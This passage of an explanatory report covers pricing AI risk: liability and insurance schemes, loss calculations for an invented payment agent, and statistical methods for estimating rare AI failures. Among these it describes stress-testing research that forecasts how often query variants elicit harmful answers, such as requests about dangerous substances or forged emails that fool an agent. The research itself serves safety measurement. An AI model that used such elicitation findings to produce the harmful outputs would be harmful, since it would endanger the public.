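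The proposal runs into the insolvency problem it is meant to solve. Suppose the $1 billion firm, whose expected harm is $1 billion a year, has a 20% chance each year of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. The court would have to award $5 billion for the firm's expected payment to match the expected harm. The firm has only $1 billion, so its expected payment is about $200 million a year. That is twenty times its earlier $10 million, but only a fifth of the expected harm. Punitive damages cover the full expected harm only if near misses are frequent enough, or the firm is rich or insured enough, for it to pay each award.

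A catastrophic risk may also produce no near miss to sue over. Weil concedes, in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. A firm could even make matters worse by eliminating the small failures that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk untouched. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and proposes setting the highest punitive damages where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk, so that firms gain most from fixing causes common to both.

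The main objection is that a court cannot measure a harm that did not happen. Almost all of the $81 billion comes from the 1 in a million chance of extinction. If another expert witness put that chance at 1 in 10 million, the total would fall to $9 billion, and no experiment could show which expert was right. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and suspects that firms would consider hiring good lawyers a safer investment than safety work.

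Weil replies that juries already put figures on harms nobody can measure, such as pain and suffering, after hearing experts on both sides. They would estimate the risk the firm should have seen in one system when it deployed it, not the chance that AI in general destroys humanity, and the way the system failed would be evidence. He adds that individual errors matter little as long as juries are not biased in one direction, because a firm responds to the award it expects on average. He also argues that regulators who write detailed safety rules need to know more than a jury, because they must know what to do about the risk as well as how large it is.

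The point about averages is weaker when firms can go bankrupt. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $100 million or $1.9 billion, an average of $1 billion. A firm worth $1 billion pays $100 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second, so its average payment is $550 million. Because bankruptcy caps large payments without raising small ones, the firm underpays on average even if juries' errors are unbiased. The comparison with regulation is stronger, although a regulator can sometimes require an obviously useful precaution without estimating the risk.

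Existing American law is another obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the compensation. Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance and strict liability, which makes a firm pay whether or not it was careless.

Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts, and that the government cover the losses if a disaster occurs. Collecting the money in advance avoids having to recover it from a bankrupt firm, but the fee still depends on estimates of harms that have not happened. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while firms keep the profits. Trout argues that governments already bear this risk, because they cannot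 credibly promise to leave the victims of a major disaster without help.

### Making other developers share the bill

Friedman proposes *shared residual liability*. If a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to the risk it posed itself. American states already do something similar with insurers. When one fails, the others contribute to a fund for its customers.

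Suppose five equally risky developers can each pay $20 billion, and one of them has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Shared liability would raise the compensation its victims receive from $20 billion to the full $100 billion. That firm's own expected loss would stay at $200 million a year, so it would have no new direct incentive to be careful. But each of the other four would now have an expected loss of $200 million a year from that firm's conduct. Friedman expects them to respond by monitoring one another, agreeing on safety practices and sharing safety tools.

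That depends on what competing laboratories can find out. The secrecy that Kierans and colleagues describe would be an obstacle, since a laboratory has particular reason to keep secrets from its competitors. The scheme would have to give them some right of inspection, or an auditor they all trusted. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law so that they would be clearly legal, though rivals could misuse the exemption to keep out newcomers.

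Deciding how much each developer should pay is also hard. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue, but these measure how big a developer is more than how careful it is. Trout makes a similar criticism of the American nuclear industry's indemnity fees. The government based them on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

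A more familiar objection is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will pay. Friedman would limit this by making the responsible firm spend everything it has before the others contribute. He adds that moral hazard already exists, because victims absorb whatever a bankrupt firm cannot pay, and that competitors are better placed than victims to limit it. He also acknowledges that the bankrupt firm might be the one best able to prevent the next disaster.

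Even the whole industry could not pay for a catastrophe on the scale of the pandemic. The scheme also applies only after a court has found the first firm liable, so it does nothing for victims who never sue or cannot prove their case.

### Insurers' estimates

An insurer also has to estimate what an AI failure would cost, and it loses money if its estimate is too low. Its figure is therefore a useful check on the company's own, provided the company knows which losses the policy covers.

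Until recently most insurers had not made a separate estimate. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that did not mention AI. Insurers have begun to remove this exposure. The Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy wording in the United States. Its new forms, which took effect in January 2026, let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against everyday claims for injury and damage. The forms define generative AI broadly enough to include systems that produce text or code.

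W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed AI exclusions, and American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms they received. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one Berkley exclusion as "absolute". It applies to policies that cover directors, professional errors and people who manage money for others.

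Leung and colleagues also list cover written specifically for AI, including these products.

| Product | What it covers | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI Liability | Claims over AI errors, including invented information | Limit of $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC AI Liability | Claims over failures of AI agents | Limit of $50 million; involves an audit |
| Munich Re aiSure | A seller's guarantee of its model's performance | On sale since 2018 |
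| Coalition Deepfake Response | The cost of responding to faked audio, images or video | Announced in December 2025 |

The survey draws mainly on public statements, so it shows what insurers say they cover and not what they would pay on a claim. The difference could matter to the invoice company if a thief used a fake video of its finance director to approve a payment. A deepfake policy might cover the cost of responding to the fraud, but recovering the stolen money would depend on the wording of a separate crime policy.

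Insurers need much the same evidence as the company needs for its own assessment. According to Trout and colleagues, an insurer should ask whether the agent only recommends actions or carries them out, how much people oversee it, and how often they override it. The insurer should also examine logs of past incidents and find out who manages the risk. Their report recommends repeated technical tests, including deliberately attacking the system and introducing faults into one agent to see whether they spread to others. Trout works for AIUC, one of the sellers in the table, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need more AI insurance and testing.

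Insurers can also be wrong. In surveys the report cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Even a well-informed insurer prices only the losses it has agreed to pay. Suppose the $1 billion firm buys a policy with a $50 million limit. The insurer's expected payout is $500,000 a year whether the firm has a 1% annual chance of causing a $100 billion disaster or a $50 million accident, so the premium doesn't reflect the difference. The premium also leaves out losses the policy excludes and harm to victims who never claim, and it includes the insurer's costs and profit.

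An exclusion is just as easy to misread, because an insurer may refuse a risk that is modest for each customer if many customers could suffer the loss at once. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on, so one defect could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Leung and colleagues cite an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but could not readily price a provider's mistake that hit many customers together.

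Compulsory insurance would make the premium more informative. Weil suggests that a regulator estimate the worst harm a system could do and require the developer to insure against it. If the $1 billion firm had to buy $10 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay out about $100 million a year and would charge at least that. The firm would then have ten times as much reason to make the harm less likely as it has uninsured. The premium would still reflect only a tenth of the expected harm, but private insurers could not cover the full $100 billion. Trout and colleagues put the limit of their capacity in the low tens of billions.

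### Two figures for two decisions

Whose losses an organisation should count depends on the decision it is making. It should count everyone's losses when deciding how much to test an AI system and how far to restrict it, but only its own when deciding how much cash to hold and how much insurance to buy.

A company that bases its caution only on the losses it would have to pay has decided that other people's losses do not matter, and it should say so openly in the assessment. Shareholders may not thank it for preventing losses that others would bear, and less careful competitors may have lower costs. These pressures do not reduce the harm, but they explain why regulators and customers may have to insist that the company count everyone's losses.

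The legal start-up should use its users' $50 million loss to decide how cautious to be, and the damages it would pay, at most $1 million, to plan its finances, with each figure weighted by the probability of the error. It should not add the two figures, because the damages go to the same users who lost the $50 million, and adding them would count part of that loss twice. Its own legal fees are an extra cost and belong in both figures.

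## Calculating the size of the liability

Banks have long estimated their loan losses by multiplying three numbers. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005) gives the expected loss on a loan as the probability that the borrower defaults, times the amount then outstanding, times the share the bank fails to recover. On a $100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss if that happens, the bank expects to lose $800. It may never lose exactly $800 on any one loan, but its average loss over thousands of similar loans should come close.

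In February 2026 Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, proposed a similar formula for automated decisions:

*expected loss per decision = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and the level of automation) × expected severity given harm*

P stands for probability. The middle factor is the chance that a failure gets past everything that might stop it. In the paper's invented example, a lender decides 1,000 loan applications a month, 3% of the decisions involve a failure, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. If 85% of failures get through, the lender loses an average of $1,275 per application, or $1.275 million a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, it loses an average of $225,000 a month.

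The multiplication is valid only if the system does no harm when it works as intended and its chance of failure stays the same however much authority it has. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the chance of failure could change with authority. It could fall if a company tests a system harder before letting it act alone, or rise if the system meets more unusual cases because it handles more decisions. To estimate the middle factor from a system's design, they also assume that every failure the system carries out does harm. The factor then depends on things a company can measure, such as how quickly staff notice an error and whether they can override it.

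*R-BED*, which Srivastava published in November 2026, keeps the three factors but relaxes these assumptions. Each factor depends on the whole configured system, so a change in permissions may alter the failure rate and the severity as well as the chance that a failure does harm. In one invented comparison, an agent fails in 4% of sessions, and 80% of those failures do harm, at an average cost of 60 currency units. A limit check reduces the 80% to 1% but raises the average cost to 70, because the failures that get through are the larger ones. Expected loss per session still falls from 1.92 to 0.028.

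*R-BED* also calculates the other two routes to harm separately. For intended behaviour, it multiplies the probability of harm by its severity, with no failure factor. For misuse, it multiplies the chance of an attempt, its chance of success and the severity of the result.

Both papers are preprints without empirical validation. The algebra is sound under the stated assumptions, but nobody has shown that companies can estimate the inputs well enough to predict real losses.

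### The invoice agent in figures

This worked example uses invented figures for the company that pays its suppliers through an AI agent. The agent pays 3,000 invoices a day, every day of the year, at an average of $1,000 each, for a total of about $1.1 billion a year.

Ordinary errors, such as paying the same invoice twice, affect 1 payment in 1,000, and the company permanently loses 20% of the money. For simplicity, we assume that it recovers four out of five wrong payments in full and loses the fifth entirely. The formula gives 0.001 × 0.2 × $1,000, or 20 cents per payment, which is $219,000 a year over 1,095,000 payments.

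The worst plausible failure is a common-cause failure in which a corrupted supplier file sends every payment to the wrong account for three days. The company pays out $9 million, recovers half and loses $4.5 million. If this has a 2% chance of happening each year, its expected loss is $90,000 a year. The 2% would be much harder to justify than the rate of ordinary errors, which the company can count.

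| | Ordinary errors | Common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 1,095 a year | 2% chance each year |
| Money sent to the wrong place | About $1.1 million a year | $9 million in three days |
| Share never recovered | 20% | 50% |
| Expected loss | $219,000 a year | $90,000 a year |

Together the two cost $309,000 a year on average, and ordinary errors account for 71% of that. But a loss of $4.5 million in three days might close the company, which duplicate invoices at this rate will never do. The company would also have to find another $9 million at once to pay the suppliers, and hope that the banks eventually returned half of the first $9 million. A manager who went by the averages would still spend most of the safety budget on duplicate invoices.

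The two recovery rates differ because a supplier who is paid twice will usually return the extra payment, but a thief or a stranger may not. If the company had applied its everyday loss rate of 20% to the diverted payments, it would have estimated a loss of $1.8 million instead of $4.5 million. Banks face a similar problem, because collateral tends to lose value in the recessions that make more borrowers default. The Basel Committee therefore tells banks to use loss rates that reflect a downturn when those are higher than normal.

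### Expected, stressed and tail loss

A single figure cannot describe both kinds of failure, so the company needs several.

| Measure | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $309,000 a year |
| Stressed loss in the three-day diversion | $4.5 million |
| Tail loss, worst 1% of years | About $4.7 million |
| Tail loss, worst 5% of years | About $2.0 million |

The company would lose about $219,000 in 98 years out of 100 and about $4.7 million in the other two, so its loss in any single year would differ considerably from the expected loss.

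The stressed loss doesn't depend on the 2%, but it does depend on other assumptions, such as how quickly staff notice. If they took a week and the company still recovered half, it would lose $10.5 million. *R-BED* requires at least one stress scenario for any system with authority to act at scale, even if its expected loss is low.

The company calculates the tail loss by averaging only the worst years. The common-cause failure happens in 2% of years, so all of the worst 1% include it. Those years cost $4.5 million plus the cost of the usual errors. In the worst 5%, only two years in every five include the failure. The others are ordinary years with slightly more errors than usual, which brings the average down to about $2.0 million.

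Banks used to rely on a different measure, *value at risk*, which is the smallest loss in the worst share of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) argued in *Expected Shortfall* for replacing it with the average loss in that share, partly because value at risk is "indifferent of how serious the losses beyond that threshold actually are". The invoice agent's value at risk for the worst 5% of years is about $247,000, the loss in a slightly bad ordinary year. If the three-day failure cost $45 million instead of $4.5 million, value at risk would stay the same, but the tail loss would rise from $2.0 million to about $18 million.

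Tail loss also has a weakness, because it depends on the probability of the rare failure. If that probability were 0.5% instead of 2%, the tail loss for the worst 1% of years would fall from $4.7 million to about $2.5 million. *R-BED* therefore reports a tail figure only when it can be calculated from a defensible distribution of losses. A company with a new AI agent will rarely have such a distribution, and should rely on the stressed loss until it does.

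### Errors that average out and errors that don't

On a typical day the agent makes three ordinary errors, but it makes none on about 1 day in 20 and six or more on about 1 day in 12. These variations largely cancel out over a year. If the errors are independent, then in 19 years out of 20 the company will fail to recover between about 190 and 250 payments and lose roughly $190,000 to $250,000. Variation in the size of invoices would widen that range somewhat. With four times as many payments, the average loss would be four times as large, but the percentage variation around it would halve.

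More payments do not make the common-cause failure more predictable. If the agent paid four times as many invoices, the three-day diversion would cost $18 million and could be just as likely as before. The formula for a single decision does not show this. Each year there is a 2% chance that the failure diverts 9,000 payments, which averages 180 a year, so each payment has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being diverted this way. Multiplying that chance by the $500 lost per payment and the number of payments correctly gives $90,000 a year. But the result would be the same if the 180 payments were diverted one at a time, whereas the agent actually diverts none in 49 years out of 50 and 9,000 in the other.

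Bank regulators make the same distinction. According to the Basel Committee, the misfortunes of individual borrowers tend to cancel out in a large portfolio of small loans, and only risks that many borrowers share have much effect on the total. Banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and cover them through interest rates and provisions. They hold capital against the rarer losses that exceed the average. The invoice company can likewise treat $219,000 a year as a running cost, but it needs insurance or spare cash to cover the $4.5 million, or a payment cap to reduce it. Without any of these, one bad year could put the company out of business before good years made up for the loss.

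Ordinary errors are not always independent either. An agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout will probably misread every invoice from that supplier until somebody corrects the problem. The company should check whether the agent's past errors came in clusters before relying on the narrow range.

Safeguards can also share a cause of failure. Suppose one check misses 10% of wrong payments and another misses 20%. If the checks fail independently, 2% of wrong payments get past both. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* allows for anything from 0% to 10%. If both checks compare payments with the same corrupted supplier record, the true figure could be close to 10%, about five times what the company would expect if it assumed independence.

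### The Knight Capital calculation

Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012 was a common-cause failure in older software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the causes. Knight had installed new code on the system that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on 1 August orders meant for the new code switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that told the function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders that it had already filled, and made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight's staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which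 then developed the same fault.

The next day Knight Capital Group (2012) put its loss at about $440 million. Its *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch* (2012) gives the total as $461.1 million, including related costs. Customers and trading partners lost confidence, and the firm had to raise $400 million from investors within days. Knight's own history would have been a poor guide to the size of this loss. The SEC describes an incident in October 2011 in which Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth as much, after trading on leftover test data.

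Srivastava and Sah use the case to illustrate their formula. They rate Knight's level of automation at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimate its maximum exposure at $500 million. They then set the $440 million loss equal to P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that the installation had about a 98% chance of failing.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because $440 million is what Knight lost on one occasion, while the formula gives the average loss over many installations. By the same reasoning, a fire that did $440,000 of damage to a $500,000 house would show that the house had been 88% likely to burn. If an installation had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing like this, the formula would give an expected loss of $450,000 per installation, and Knight could still have lost $440 million when one failed. A single loss is some evidence of how severe a failure can be, but to estimate the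 probability of failure, Knight would also have had to count the installations that went well.

The calculation also treats the level of automation as the probability of harm. The 0.9 describes how much the system does without people, which need not equal the share of failures that cause harm. In the paper's lending example, an automation level of 0.9 is paired with an 85% chance of harm. Using 85% in the Knight calculation gives a failure probability of about 104%, which is impossible. Keeping 0.9 but using the SEC's loss figure of $460 million gives 102%. The calculation also uses $500 million, an assumed maximum, where the formula requires an average.

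The paper's estimate of what better oversight would have achieved is no more reliable. Srivastava and Sah calculate that automatic shutdowns and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the loss by 83%, to about $74 million. But they assume that these measures would have cut the probability of harm from 90% to 15%, and the 83% comes mostly from that assumption. They acknowledge that the relationship between automation and harm is an open question. In *R-BED*, A now stands for the configured system instead of a level of automation, so it is clearly not a probability.

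Knight had good reason to take more care even without the 98% figure. The SEC found that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server. Even if only 1 installation in 10,000 went this badly, the average loss would be $46,000 per installation, far more than the cost of having a second technician check eight servers.

### Counting each loss once

The invoice company could easily list the three-day diversion twice, as "an attacker changes the supplier records" under misuse and as "the agent pays the wrong accounts" under failure. If the company doesn't know how much two entries overlap, *R-BED* puts their combined expected loss between the larger entry and the sum of the two. For entries of $90,000 and $60,000, the combined expected loss is between $90,000 and $150,000, and a cautious company would use $150,000.

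When a system fails at a task, the value it fails to deliver is easy to confuse with the damage it does. Abbas and colleagues separate the two. If the agent pays an invoice late, the company might miss a $20 discount for prompt payment and owe a $15 late fee. Both are losses, but if the company has already left the $20 out of the agent's benefits, it should count only the $15 as a cost of the failure.

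Counting a safeguard twice makes the total too low. The company based its 20% figure for unrecovered money on records of what was still missing after the banks had returned what they could. If an analyst then halved the loss because banks usually return half of a mistaken payment, they would be counting the money the banks returned twice.

### What people would have lost

The people who would otherwise do the job also make mistakes, so the agent adds less than $309,000 a year to the company's losses. *R-BED* defines *incremental loss*, which can be negative, as the loss with the AI system minus the loss under a stated alternative.

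Suppose clerks would get 1 payment in 500 wrong and recover the same share of the money. Their ordinary errors would then cost $438,000 a year. Their worst plausible failure might be an employee stealing $500,000 before anyone notices, with a 1% chance of this happening each year.

| | Clerks | Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from ordinary errors | $438,000 | $219,000 | −$219,000 |
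| Expected loss from the worst plausible failure | $5,000 | $90,000 | +$85,000 |
| Total expected loss | $443,000 | $309,000 | −$134,000 |
| Stressed loss | $500,000 | $4.5 million | +$4 million |

On average the agent saves the company $134,000 a year, but it makes the worst plausible failure nine times as expensive. A company needs to compare the stressed losses as well as the totals, because if it compared only the totals, it would report that the agent had reduced its risk.

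The baseline has to be what the company would do without the agent. If it would otherwise keep its old payment software, which could also send a whole day's payments to the wrong accounts, comparing the agent with clerks would exaggerate the extra danger. The company also needs evidence for the baseline. Clerks' error rates from two years ago may reflect a different mix of invoices, so it would be fairer to assign similar invoices at random to the clerks and the agent and compare the results.

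### Reporting a range

The $309,000 figure is less precise than it looks because part of it comes from guesses. Suppose the company's staff believe that the common-cause failure has a 1% to 4% chance of happening each year, that they would take two to five days to notice it, and that the company would lose 30% to 70% of the money.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1% | 4% |
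| Money diverted | $6 million | $15 million |
| Share never recovered | 30% | 70% |
| Stressed loss | $1.8 million | $10.5 million |
| Expected loss | $18,000 a year | $420,000 a year |

Each input varies by at most a factor of four, but the highest expected loss is about 23 times the lowest. The company cannot tell whether the rare failure costs more or less on average than the ordinary errors. Reporting only the middle estimate of $90,000 would hide this uncertainty.

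Each end of the range assumes that all three guesses are wrong in the same direction, so the true figure probably lies between them. But the company should not count on the errors cancelling out. If its staff are slow to notice the diversion, the recipient has longer to move the money, and the company will probably recover less of it.

Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a new check would halve the probability of the failure. It would then save between $9,000 and $210,000 a year, so it would be worth buying at $5,000 a year even at the low end. The company has to calculate this saving directly. If it compared opposite ends of the separate ranges for losses without the check ($18,000 to $420,000) and with it ($9,000 to $210,000), the check would appear to do anything from adding $192,000 to its losses to saving $411,000. Those extremes combine a low estimate of the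 failure's probability and cost in one case with a high estimate in the other, although the uncertainty is the same in both. *R-BED* gives a similar example for a monitoring policy, in which comparing separate ranges puts the avoided loss anywhere from −7,976 to 11,576 currency units. When both sides of the comparison use the same inputs, the range narrows to between 252 and 6,912, and the policy reduces expected loss throughout.

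## Estimating how likely a rare failure is

The invoice company can count its agent's ordinary errors, but the 2% annual chance that a corrupted supplier file diverts three days of payments was a guess, because failures that rare have seldom happened often enough to count. Testing can replace part of the guess with evidence, although a long run of tests without a failure proves less than most people expect.

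### What clean tests prove

Suppose the company gives a test copy of the agent 2,995 invoices, and the agent pays them all correctly. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 invoices would pass this test about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, though it may be.

If the agent fails on a share *p* of invoices and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is

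*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

which is roughly 3 divided by *n*. This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. In the table, the first three trial counts come from *R-BED*. The last is the number the company would need to show that the agent fails less than once a year on average.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 109,500 |
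| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,095 |
| 1 in 1,095,000 | About 3.3 million | 1 |

After 2,995 trials without a failure, the agent could still fail 1,095 times a year. Showing that it fails less than once a year would take about three years' worth of payments with no failures.

The true failure rate may be far below this limit, but it can also be above it. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 invoices passes this test 5% of the time. If the agent fails once during the test, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same limit. It can't fix the fault and carry on counting, because the repaired agent is a different configured system. *R-BED* also requires the company to choose the highest tolerable rate before testing. If the company needs a rate below 1 in 1,000 and has run only 299 clean trials, whether the agent meets that rate remains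 unresolved, and the company must not treat the agent as safe.

The estimate also depends on how many failures the grader notices. If the grader misses half of them, 2,995 apparently clean trials rule out only rates above about 1 in 500. What counts as a failure affects the estimate too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of requests, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any answer where the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. Under any of these definitions, models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the number of failures they would produce at scale.

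Independence is the hardest condition to meet. All 2,995 test invoices relied on the same intact supplier file, so they provide no evidence about what happens when the file is corrupt. The chance of that failure is more naturally measured per year, and ruling out an annual chance above 2% would take 149 years without a diversion.

The company can learn more by deliberately corrupting the supplier file in the test copy. This will show how often the safeguards stop the payments when the file is corrupt, though not how often the file becomes corrupt. The results also need careful interpretation. In one of *R-BED*'s invented examples, 12 of 40 forced failures cause harm without a safeguard, and 1 of 80 does with it. The raw rates suggest that the safeguard prevents 96% of the harm. A more cautious comparison, between the lowest plausible rate without the safeguard and the highest plausible rate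 with it, supports a claim of only a 59% reduction.

### The driverless-car record

Developers of driverless cars faced this problem before developers of AI agents did. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. There were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in America, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

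Companies have since accumulated much of this exposure by carrying passengers. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Evidence about injuries arrived sooner than evidence about deaths because injuries are more common. In a 2025 study of the first 56.7 million of these miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than expected from human drivers in the same places.

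That study could not settle RAND's question. Even if nobody had died in those 56.7 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would have been about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. A car that avoids most collisions is probably less deadly too, but that is an inference about fatal crashes from data on other kinds of crashes.

The invoice company could make a similar inference from near misses, such as false changes to the supplier file that a clerk catches in time. It would have less evidence than Waymo, because few companies have a human baseline as well measured as road deaths per mile. Most don't know how often their clerks would have accepted a false change. Driving on public roads also exposed the public to the risk the developers were measuring, which is one reason to release a system in stages.

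### Forecasting from small tests

A test that records only success or failure discards useful information. Two forged emails may both fail to fool the agent in a test, even though one would fool it once in 10,000 tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this difference to predict failures that a small test does not produce.

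The researchers first measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They then use the ten highest values to study how the maximum rises with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers extremes such as record floods, suggests that −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the highest elicitation probability, should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the results of the small test and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

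Suppose the company tests 1,000 forged emails. The most effective email in a typical 100 fools the agent once in a million tries, and the most effective of all 1,000 fools it once in 10,000. These chances are 10^-6 and 10^-4, so the tenfold increase in emails shrank the exponent by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase also shrinks the exponent by a third.

| Forged emails | Chance that the most effective one works on a single try | Source |
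|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Even if the agent accepted no forged emails during the test, the company should expect that someone who tried 100,000 of them would find one that works one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests about each substance, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most dangerous ones was too low 72% of the time.

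The difference between the methods was larger when the team forecast the share of queries that would exceed a given elicitation probability. Their method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler one by a factor of at least 2,000. A curve that fits ordinary queries well can therefore be almost useless for predicting the rare ones that cause most of the harm.

A tenfold error would still matter to the invoice company, because its $90,000 expected loss from the diversion could then be anything from $9,000 to $900,000. The main experiments also measured only the probability of one specific sentence, which a developer can calculate in a single run from the probabilities the model gives to each word. This is narrower than the probability of harm, because a model can express the same dangerous instructions in many other ways. Encouragingly, in a smaller experiment that sampled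 complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of the highest probability were typically within a factor of 1.5.

The team tested simulated deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the small test. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this because finding the true answer would cost too much. A forecast based on ten points is also sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

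### Making a rare failure more common

Another approach, called *importance sampling*, is to alter the model so that it fails more often and then correct for the alteration. Suppose the agent accepts a certain forged email once in 10,000 tries. In 500 tries, the company would most likely see no acceptances. If an altered copy accepts the email once in 10 tries, the company will see about 50. Each acceptance was 1,000 times as likely in the altered copy, so the company counts it as a thousandth of an acceptance. The total is about 0.05 in 500 tries, or 1 in 10,000, which is the original agent's rate. In practice the correction differs for each response, and the company calculates it from the probabilities that the two models assign to the response's words.

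In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why it is worth estimating how likely a rare failure is. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they recorded the model's single most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
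|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On a single-answer test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would look equally safe, and both would seem to refuse almost everything. To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples, the team adjusted each model's internal activity to make such answers more likely. The results were much the same as with ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, the team could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

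The altered model may fail in different ways from the original. If it rarely produces one important kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the omission. The method also requires access to the model's internal weights, which a company that rents a model usually does not have. Angell and colleagues used another language model, which can make mistakes, to decide which answers were harmful. Their most extreme estimates are also hard to check, since 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm a probability of 1 in a billion.

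Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, addressed the last problem by choosing events whose true probability they could establish independently. They trained a copy of the model to produce each event more often, while limiting how far it departed from the original. For a group of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On the smaller of their two models, estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time.

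These results are impressive for such tiny probabilities, but the events included particular words appearing in a text, and the larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues would like to predict events such as the deletion of a company's database, but nobody has yet shown that the method works for a long sequence of actions by a modern agent.

Other researchers avoid building an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts physicists' methods for studying rare events. When Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none, though they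 had a competing method of their own.

### Estimating a failure nobody can produce

All these sampling methods depend on producing the failure at least once. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the network, without needing to observe one. In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If a separate feature in the network causes each one, and each feature is active 1% of the time, the chance that all 20 are active together is 10^-40, which is too small to measure by sampling.

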